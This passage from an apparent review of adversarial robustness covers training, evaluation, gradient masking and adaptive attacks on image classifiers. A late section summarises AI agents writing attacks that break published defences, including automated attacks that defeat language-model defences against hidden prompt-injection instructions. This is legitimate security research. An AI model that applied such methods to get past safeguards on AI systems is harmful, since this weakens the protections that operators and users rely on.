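The TRADES paper reported 56.6% robust and 84.9% clean accuracy with β = 6 and a wide residual network. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 47.0% robust accuracy under a similar attack. Most of this gain of nearly ten points turned out to depend on when training stopped rather than on the loss.

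### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks get worse on new images if they train for too long, whereas ordinary deep networks can usually train until they fit the training set perfectly without this happening. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, cutting the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs. Robust accuracy on the test images reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then dropped to 48.6% while the robust loss on the training images kept falling.

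They called this robust overfitting and saw it on every dataset they tried. The figures below are robust accuracies under PGD. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Budget | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

In robust overfitting, the network keeps resisting multi-step attacks on its training images, but this resistance carries over less and less to new images. This differs from the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training, where multi-step attacks succeed even on the training images.

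TRADES overfits too. In a reproduction by Rice and colleagues, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at the best checkpoint to 49.4% at the end of training. They also stopped plain PGD training at its best checkpoint and tested the resulting model with the attack Zhang and colleagues had used on TRADES. Its robust accuracy was 57.7%, slightly higher than the published 56.6% for TRADES.

Later tests with AutoAttack give TRADES a small lead in robust accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained two networks three times with each method and kept the best checkpoints. TRADES had 0.9 points more robust accuracy on both networks, but 3.3 and 2.1 points less clean accuracy. So TRADES is mainly useful for choosing a point on the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and does little to improve the trade-off itself.

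The usual remedies for overfitting worked no better than early stopping. Rice and colleagues tried smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on large weights, cutout (blanking out a random square of each image) and mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels). A small residual network finished training with 51.2% robust accuracy using cutout and 50.9% using mixup. Early stopping, with 1,000 training images held out to decide when to stop, gave 53.1%. Choosing the best checkpoint on the test set added only 0.2 points, so there is little reason to do so. Larger networks reached higher peak robust accuracy but then overfitted too.

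### Perturbing and averaging the weights

Early stopping gives up what a network could still learn from its training images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that a network stopped near epoch 100 resists attacks on only about 60% of its training images, compared with over 80% after 200 epochs. The paper also found that as overfitting sets in, small changes to the weights raise the adversarial loss more sharply, and that methods that generalise better end at weights where such changes raise it less.

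Its remedy is to attack the weights as well as the images. For each batch, PGD first perturbs the images. One gradient step then moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the whole batch, with the change v_l in each layer l limited to a small fraction γ of the size of that layer's weights, ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖. The optimiser computes its gradient at these worsened weights but applies the update to the original ones:

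$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L(w + v).$$

The network can then reach a low training loss only where small changes in its weights do little harm. A γ of about 0.005 worked well, and the extra step lengthened training by about 8%. Random weight changes of that size had no useful effect.

Weight perturbation raised the robust accuracy of a small residual network on CIFAR-10 from 44.4% to 54.7% at the end of training, but only from 52.8% to 55.4% at the best checkpoint. With a wide network under AutoAttack, it added 1.4 points to PGD training and 3.1 to TRADES. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the gain mainly to a reduction in robust overfitting. It also reports that larger perturbations lower robust accuracy even at the best checkpoint, probably because the network uses capacity to resist them.

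Weight averaging is simpler and needs no extra gradient computation. The designer keeps a running average of the weights, as Pan did to reset collapsed networks, and uses it as the finished network. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, this added about six points to the robust accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues collected AutoAttack results for the same kind of small network from several papers. Averaging gave 49.9% robust and 83.5% clean accuracy, and weight perturbation gave 50.1% and 81.1%. The settings differ between papers, but averaging looks like the better first choice because it adds almost no computation and keeps more clean accuracy.

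### More images

With all these methods, networks still resist attacks on a much larger share of training images than test images. The overfitted network in the weight-perturbation paper resisted attacks on 84% of its training images but only 43% of its test images, whereas the gap in ordinary training is usually below ten points. The larger gap suggests that the network needs more training data.

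The TRADES penalty doesn't use labels, so unlabelled photographs can help. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a procedure called robust self-training. An ordinary classifier trained on the labelled images first predicts labels for the unlabelled ones. The robust network then trains on both sets, with the penalty applied to every image. When Rice and colleagues tried this with 500,000 extra images, the robust accuracy of their best checkpoint rose to 59.8%. Of the remedies they tested, only this one clearly improved on early stopping alone.

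Researchers later turned to generative models, which can produce as many images as a designer has the compute to train on. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests submitted models with AutoAttack, shows how the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 improved. In the names of wide residual networks, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is a width factor.

| Method | Year | Network | Extra images | Clean | Robust |
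|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 2018 | 34-10 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 2019 | 34-10 | None | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Self-training | 2019 | 28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Generated data | 2021 | 70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Better diffusion models | 2023 | 70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Compute-efficient scaling | 2024 | 94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |

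Several things change from row to row, but other leaderboard entries help to separate their effects. One 2020 method appears twice with the 70-16 network, once with extra images and once without. The extra images raised its robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9% and its clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1%.

The quality of synthetic images can matter more than their number. With the 28-10 network, 100 million images from the 2021 method gave 63.4%, while 20 million from the better diffusion models gave 67.3%. The training recipes probably differ in other ways, so better images may not explain the whole gain.

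The 2021 method was also used to train three networks of different sizes on the same number of synthetic images, which isolates the effect of size. Robust accuracy was 58.5% for a small residual network, 63.4% for the 28-10 network and 66.1% for the 70-16 network. Clean accuracy rose only from 87.4% to 88.7%. When Mądry and colleagues compared two networks, the larger one mostly improved clean accuracy and added only two points of robustness. They had just 50,000 training images, which may have been too few for the larger network to use its capacity.

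### Has anyone beaten 73.7%?

The newest CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench date from 2024. One of them, MeanSparse, modifies the record network after training and scores 75.3% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the modification lowers that to 73.1%, below the unmodified network's score.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports that replacing the record network's final layer raised its robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered its clean accuracy by 1.8 points. The new layer compares an image with typical examples of each class, which it estimates partly from the other images in the same batch. Wang acknowledges that the layer obscures gradients, and designed a special attack to account for this. Defences of this kind have often failed when other people attacked them, so 73.7% remains the figure to rely on.

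### Scaling laws

The record network came out of an attempt to predict how far scaling could go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and used seven sets of images of different quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it is

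$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48,$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The loss is the TRADES loss with β = 5. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. Nothing reduces the third.

For real generators, the formula includes FID, a standard image quality score that is zero for perfect images and higher for worse ones. The constant 0.48 becomes 0.48(1 + FID)^0.16, and 9.89 becomes 9.89(1 + FID)^−0.28. The best generator had an FID of 1.65, which raises the first constant from 0.48 to 0.56.

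The record network has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million synthetic images, counting repeats. For these values, the formula gives a loss of about 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.56 = 0.70, so a larger network and more images of the same quality could remove at most a fifth of the loss. The exponents are so small that halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images.

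Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss (L) to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their networks, accuracy = 1.26 − 0.75L. A loss of 0.48, their predicted minimum with unlimited weights and unlimited perfect images, corresponds to about 90% accuracy. With unlimited images from the best generator, the same line gives a maximum accuracy of about 84%.

Training takes roughly 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations, or about 1.4 × 10²¹ for the record network. The constant is large partly because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in an image. The attack also increases it, since each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Matching human performance would take an estimated 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

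The estimate extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude, so its exact value is unreliable. The formula was more useful within its own range, where it indicated that the previous record-holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the previous record-holder. The formula also suggests that a designer can halve the network from its most efficient size by using about 10% more training computation, which is worthwhile if the network will be run often.

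### When the attack changes the picture

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, or that the attack changed some images so much that their original labels no longer fit. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that the record network misclassified under AutoAttack or without any attack, and asked people to label the attacked versions. On average, people chose the correct label about 64% of the time, 25 percentage points lower than for the clean versions of the same images.

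Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also correctly label the 7,371 images that the network got right, which gives a human accuracy of 90.5%. They classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid. About 39% of these appear to show an object of another class, and most of the people misclassified them in the same way as the network. In the others, the original object is hard to make out. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and human accuracy to 96.5%.

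The close match between 90.5% and the predicted ceiling may be partly luck. There were only three human participants, all members of the research team, and the perturbations targeted the record network, so a different network would have produced different images. Even so, the invalid images weaken the view that 8/255 is a cautious budget. A perturbation of that size can fool a fragile network by exploiting its quirks, without changing what the picture shows, but to fool a robust network it sometimes has to change the content.

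### ImageNet

Most ImageNet results use a budget of 4/255, half the usual budget for CIFAR-10, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. In 2020 the best checkpoint that Rice and colleagues measured had 37.3% robust accuracy. Wang retested four later models with a shortened set of attacks on 5,000 validation images. The best two reached 58.3% and 58.5% robust accuracy, with clean accuracies of about 78%. The full AutoAttack might lower both robust figures. The second model also uses MeanSparse, whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by two points under an adapted attack, so the 58.3% figure is probably safer.

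The mean scores are lower, at 46.7% robust and 73.1% clean accuracy for the 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). Ordinary networks with the same architectures have a median clean accuracy of 83.1%.

### Must robustness cost clean accuracy?

Bunzel made the same comparison for all four RobustBench rankings, using published accuracies for ordinary networks. Where the architectures matched exactly, models defended under ℓ∞ budgets were on average 7.9 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. These averages include many older models, and the ordinary networks came from other people's training recipes. Still, hardly anyone disputes that there is a gap, though researchers disagree about whether it comes from the task itself or from current training methods.

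Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a dataset where no classifier can have both the highest clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. One input, +1 or −1, matches the label with probability 0.95. Suppose there are also 1,000 weak inputs, each equal to 0.1 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each weak input is nearly useless alone, but the sign of their average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.2 can shift every weak input from one class's average to the other's, making a classifier that relies on them wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first input keeps 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Their proof implies that a classifier with 99.9% clean accuracy in this example can have at most 1.9% robust accuracy, however much data it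 trains on.

Zhang and colleagues gave an even simpler case, a number line divided into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A perfect classifier has a robust error of 100%, because the other label is never more than ε away. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% with or without an attack.

Real images may not be like this. Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between images of different classes in several standard datasets, including CIFAR-10, and found that it exceeded twice the usual budget. The balls around the images therefore don't overlap, so a classifier that is right everywhere in them exists. They attributed the gap to training methods that fail to find such a classifier. But their argument covers only the images in the datasets, and the existence of a classifier doesn't mean that a network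 can learn it from 50,000 examples. The invalid images also suggest that, at 8/255, some pictures lie closer to another class than those distances imply.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* compares how many examples it takes to learn an accurate classifier and a robust one. Its data model, which Wang and colleagues restate, has two classes of d-dimensional inputs, with noisy points scattered around the centre θ* for one class and −θ* for the other. For a suitable noise level, a single example is enough to learn an accurate linear classifier, but a robust one needs a number of examples that grows roughly as √d.

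The linear case from the start of the report shows why. A classifier that estimates its weights from a few examples picks up noise in every weight. On clean inputs most of these errors cancel, but they add up in ε‖w‖₁, the amount by which an attacker can lower the score. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise only by a factor of √n, and the model allows noise with variance proportional to √d, so n has to grow roughly in proportion to √d. With enough examples the weights approach θ*, which is both accurate and robust as long as ε is small compared with θ*. In this model, then, the gap comes from a shortage of data, not from a conflict between accuracy and robustness.

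The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation better than they fit Tsipras and colleagues' construction. Clean and robust accuracy rose together as researchers added images. Adding 50 million good synthetic images raised the 70-16 network's clean accuracy from 85.3% to 93.3% and its robust accuracy from 57.1% to 70.7%. With a fixed amount of data, clean and robust accuracy clearly conflict, as the experiments with β show.

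Some of the gap in clean accuracy remains. On RobustBench, an undefended 28-10 network has 94.8% clean accuracy, while the most robust defended network of that size has 92.2%, even though it was trained on 20 million more images. One entry avoids this loss by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. It reaches 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy, but it needs two large networks.

The methods of 2026 have narrowed the gap only slightly. Wang and colleagues studied training images that the network classifies correctly but that a perturbation of just ε/10 can make it misclassify. Weakening the attack on these images during training improved clean accuracy and hardly changed robust accuracy. Adding this change and a new penalty to a strong 2023 method raised a small network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.1% to 82.8% and its robust accuracy from 50.7% to 51.7%. *Improving Adversarial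 Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports larger gains in robustness for some networks, but with a modest loss of clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues' gains of about a point on both measures are much smaller than those from the synthetic images, which gave the 70-16 network eight points of clean accuracy and more than thirteen of robust accuracy.

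## Testing whether the robustness is real

Because measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, a better attack can lower the figure but never raise it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, suggest running many attacks and scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. For a network f, n test images and a set of attacks 𝒜, the figure to report is then

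$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big],$$

where a(x_i) is the image that attack a produces, and the bracket counts 1 if the network still gives the right label and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a network is tested on ten images, and one attack fools it on images 1 to 5 while another fools it on images 4 to 8. Accuracy is 50% under each attack alone, but the network withstands both attacks on only 20% of the images. An evaluator who runs both attacks and reports the lower accuracy will publish 50%, which anyone can refute by running the same attacks and counting every image that at least one of them fools.

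### The defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without offering a proof. Seven owed their apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking caused by the defence's design rather than by what the network learned in training. The researchers broke six of these seven completely and the other partly.

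Some of these defences contained a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient can't guide an attack. The designers combined the encoding with adversarial training, using an attack they had adapted to it, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255.

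Athalye and colleagues got around the missing derivative with a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence to compute the output, but replaces the non-differentiable step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If the step only cleans up the image, as JPEG compression does, the replacement can return its input unchanged. The attack reduced the thermometer network's accuracy to 30%, compared with 47% for Mądry and colleagues' network, which used adversarial training without the encoding. The encoding had made the network less robust because the network had trained against a weak attack.

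Other defences used randomness, so the gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. One of them randomly resized and padded each image, like the runner-up in the 2017 competition. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging the gradient over random draws at every step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

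A third group of defences ran such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move each image towards more typical ones, fell from a claimed 46% accuracy under attack to 9%.

The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training. The attacks on Mądry and colleagues' network succeeded on many images, but on no more than the original paper's results had suggested. That network is an ordinary differentiable classifier with nothing in front of it to block gradients, and its designers had already run all the tests for masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend. The other defence trained a network partly on adversarial examples generated from an earlier one. Its reported accuracy was only 16% at half the usual perturbation budget, where PGD training gives over 70%, so holding up under re-evaluation is little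 evidence that a defence is strong.

### Run AutoAttack first

Many evaluations fail because the attack's settings are badly chosen. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid this by using the same settings for every network (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, 2020).

The first of its four attacks is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole ball. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search starts broad and becomes finer. With cross-entropy as the loss, this version beat the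 best of six fixed settings of PGD on 32 of 43 networks.

The second attack uses the same search with a different loss. Cross-entropy has a weakness that a defence can exploit by accident. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, and the first is correct. Its probability is 0.87 and the gradient is informative. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no prediction, but the other probabilities are now so small that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero, and the gradient becomes exactly zero too. Croce and Hein therefore divide one difference between scores by another:

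$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

z_y is the score of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, while the first two look for the largest loss within the budget. The fourth, Square, makes random changes and keeps the ones that help, using no gradients and up to 5,000 queries per image.

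The table shows the accuracy of five networks from Croce and Hein's tests under each attack. The first four are CIFAR-10 networks, attacked at budgets of 8/255 or 0.031.

| Network | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, DLR loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Neural level sets | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
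| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.8% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

On the first network, the three gradient-based attacks gave results within half a point of each other and Square did worse, which is normal when gradients are useful to the attacks. Because of the scaling problem, almost every entry of the level-set network's cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing the network's scores by a constant made PGD effective again. FAB was ineffective against k-winners-take-all, where Square did best. Square was also the strongest of the four attacks on all nine MNIST networks.

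Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 deterministic networks from published papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in 48 cases, by more than 10 points in 13 and by more than 30 in 8. In the remaining case, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which had taken 180 restarts of PGD. One MNIST network has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.3%. AutoAttack measured 94.0%, so even the strongest possible attack would lower that figure by less than one point.

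They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test, not a final one. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, cites a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### Look for masked gradients

Robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack is more believable if the model's gradients are useful for finding adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that they are not, and the checks below cover them.

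1. Plot the loss against the number of attack steps. It should climb and level off, and more steps or another step size should hardly change the result. On a k-winners-take-all network the loss jumped up and down throughout 400 steps of PGD, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck.
2. Raise ε until accuracy reaches zero. An attacker with no limit can replace the image with one of another class, so any accuracy left at a very large budget means that the attack is failing. The published attacks on one generative classifier did not bring its accuracy to zero even at ε = 0.5 on MNIST, where an attacker can turn every image grey.
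3. Compare one gradient step with many. The single step should do less damage.
4. Compare white-box attacks with transfer attacks and gradient-free ones. The designers of thermometer encoding had measured 80% under their white-box attack and 67% under a transfer attack, so the warning was in their own results.
5. Try at least 100,000 random points in the ball around an image that the gradient attack failed on. They shouldn't include an adversarial example.

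A bad result in any of these is strong evidence of masking, but good results in all of them are weaker evidence against it. Transfer attacks, for example, often fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers now treat the list as a sufficient test. They are mainly concerned with defences that inject random noise into the network.

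Masking can also occur in well-regarded methods. Talluri cites work that found it in TRADES at certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and β, so the checks are worth running on a plain adversarially trained network too.

### How published figures have fared

RobustBench lists two robust accuracies for every CIFAR-10 defence, one from AutoAttack and one from the strongest known attack. Comparing them with the originally published figures that Croce and Hein collected shows how much of each defence's claimed robust accuracy remained under these attacks.

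| Defence | Published | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 18.5% | 7.4% |
| Restricted hidden space | 32.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% robust accuracy for their wide network in 2017, and the network they released now scores 44.0%. These may be different networks, since their clean accuracies differ slightly and Croce and Hein give 47.0% as the published figure, but the loss is at most three points. The first two defences in the table seemed much more robust than this network but turned out to be several points less robust. Four defences on the leaderboard score below 1.5%, hardly better than an undefended network, which scores 0.0%.

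For most entries the last two columns agree. The largest exceptions are k-winners-take-all and a defence that adds a neural ODE, a layer that transforms its input by following a differential equation, to an existing robust network. RobustBench flags both AutoAttack results as potentially unreliable. The existing network scores 66.6%. With the ODE layer added, it scored 71.3% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of almost five points, but its accuracy dropped to 64.2% when evaluators also used perturbations computed on the original network. The layer had therefore reduced robustness by about two points, and its main effect was to hinder the attack.

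RobustBench's flag does not catch everything, and it missed two MeanSparse results. An adapted attack erased MeanSparse's apparent gain on the record network, and the same happened on another network, where its score fell from 72.1% to 68.9%, below the 71.1% of the same network without MeanSparse. When a defence adds a component to a robust network, one of the first things an evaluator should try is attacking the original network and transferring the resulting adversarial examples to the modified one, which takes little effort.

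### Write an attack for this defence

An adaptive attack is one that the evaluator designs after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of the defence and constrained only by the threat model. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that hardly any defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been published with an adaptive evaluation, and broke or substantially weakened every one without new techniques. The original evaluators had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering what the new defence required.

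For example, Tramèr and colleagues attacked k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, here the top tenth, and sets the others to zero. A tiny change in the image alters which outputs are in the top tenth, and the loss jumps. When they plotted the loss along a random direction, they saw a series of plateaus, even though they changed the image by at most 0.1%. The gradient measures the slope of the plateau that the image is on, but contains no information about the jumps on either side.

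An attacker can still find the overall trend by comparing points further apart, just as someone standing on a flat stair can tell which way is up by comparing heights a few stairs apart. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around each point from 20,000 random perturbations, each about as large as the budget, and took 100 steps along it. This reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. AutoAttack had left 18.5% accuracy on a different network with the same defence, so it had detected most of the problem but not all.

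Against some defences, a fixed suite of attacks optimises the wrong objective. One of the thirteen defences tries to detect adversarial images by adding noise to the input and rejecting the image if the class scores shift in an unusual way. PGD tends to produce images that the network is far too confident about, while attacks that look for the smallest perturbation stop close to a decision boundary, where noise easily changes the answer. The detector can spot both kinds of image, and running either attack for more steps won't help.

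Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image of another class and searched for a perturbation that reproduced that image's scores. The detector, which had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%, caught 17% of the resulting images. When they averaged the same objective over the defence's noise, it caught none.

When a defence uses randomness, the evaluator has to state whether the attacker can retry, because no suite can settle that. The generative classifier from the second check samples too few random values, so it misclassifies an unperturbed image 5–10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, an attacker who submits the same unperturbed image 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one error. Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on whether the threat model allows retries.

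Another defence passed its output through log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y but makes the gradient numerically unstable. Deleting that step was enough to break the defence. A person reading the code may notice the step in minutes, but a program that treats the network as a black box cannot detect it. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". In general, they advise keeping the attack simple, attacking the whole defence at once where possible, and checking that a higher loss means a more successful attack.

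### Have an AI agent try

Part of the testing could be automated without understanding the defence. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces AutoAttack's hand-picked combination of attacks with one that a search procedure builds from the same kinds of attack. Writing a new attack, however, requires the ability to read the defence's code.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break defences. It contains 51 implementations of defences from 46 research papers, and 24 from a self-study course, where known defences were rewritten to be short and easy to analyse. The model receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return perturbed versions of the images within the usual size limit. The task suits automation because a program can score it by checking the size of the perturbations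 and counting the errors. An attack succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half of what it was on the original images.

The agent worked in four stages: run the defence on an image, make the defence differentiable, take one gradient step, then take many. Of the 51 real defences, the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 through the first stage, 22 through the second, 13 through the third and 11 through the last. It failed most often on messy code. When a defence obfuscated its gradients, the model never correctly identified a fix, which an adaptive attack requires. Even giving the model a published attack on the defence did not help significantly. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

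The last two rows below come from the final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which added newer models.

| Attacker | Course defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Even a perfect attacker would score below 100% on the real defences, because some of them work. Mądry and colleagues' network, for example, keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under every known attack. Running the best models of early 2025 cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so even a modest chance of success was worth the money.

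These models are well over a year old, and the results from 2026 are much stronger, though they concern language models, not images. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents a library of more than 30 known attack methods, a scoring program and a fixed compute budget, and let them invent new methods. The best new method succeeded 100% of the time against SecAlign, a model adversarially trained to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. The attack wasn't tailored to SecAlign, since the agents had developed it on unrelated models and a different task. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested five defences against the same kind of hidden instruction. All five had almost completely stopped a fixed set of attacks, but an automated attacker that adapted to each defence got past four of them.

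*Claudini* argues that attacks by AI agents should be the minimum standard for evaluating a defence. That seems right, at least for new defences. The 2020 claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated was true of the tools available then but no longer holds in general. However, an agent's failure to break a defence, like any other failed attack, doesn't prove that the defence is robust.

### What defence papers do now

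Papers on image defences now routinely report AutoAttack, and it changes their conclusions. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, from June 2026, adds a small module to an adversarially trained ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the module raises accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but by only 3.0 points under AutoAttack. Two older modules in the same comparison would have looked like improvements under PGD alone, where they gained 0.9 and 2.2 points, but they lost 0.9 and 0.6 points under AutoAttack.

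Work on language models is further behind. According to *AutoDojo*, most defences against hidden instructions are still evaluated by a single success rate against a fixed list of handwritten attacks.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) is a harder case for the image literature. Its network is built from coupled oscillators, units whose states rotate and pull on their neighbours. Habibi and colleagues trained it without adversarial examples, yet they report 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, above the record of 73.7%. Because the network starts from random states, they used the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, with gradients averaged over 20 draws. They also ran PGD with 10 to 100 steps, Square, and transfer attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50.

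This evaluation is more careful than most of the 2018 defences had, but there are still good reasons to doubt the number. The closest competitor Habibi and colleagues list under the same protocol, at 71.3%, uses a diffusion model to clean each image before classifying it. Talluri cites work in which such defences collapsed once attackers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness, so a high score under this protocol has been wrong before. Tramèr and colleagues also stress that transfer attacks need a source close to the target, and a ResNet-50 is very unlike an oscillator network.

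Habibi and colleagues list five tests, none of which is an attack designed around the oscillators. They report that robustness drops sharply and clean accuracy improves when each oscillator has four dimensions instead of two. They interpret this as a sign that robustness depends on particular dynamics, but it could also mean that the two-dimensional version interferes with the attack. An evaluator could test this by computing perturbations on the four-dimensional version, or on a version that starts from fixed states, and transferring them to the network that scored 76.6%.

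## Proving that no allowed perturbation changes the answer

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no attack within the budget can succeed. It computes bounds on a trained network's outputs under all allowed perturbations, rather than searching for a single harmful one.

The possible outputs form the reachable set. For a network f, an image x and a budget ε, it is

$$\mathcal{Z}_\epsilon(x) = \{\, f(x+\delta) : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

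Each point in the reachable set is a list of class scores. The margin against a wrong class is the true class's score minus the wrong class's score. For each wrong class (there are nine on CIFAR-10), the verifier looks for the smallest margin in the set. If all of these smallest margins are positive, no allowed perturbation changes the answer.

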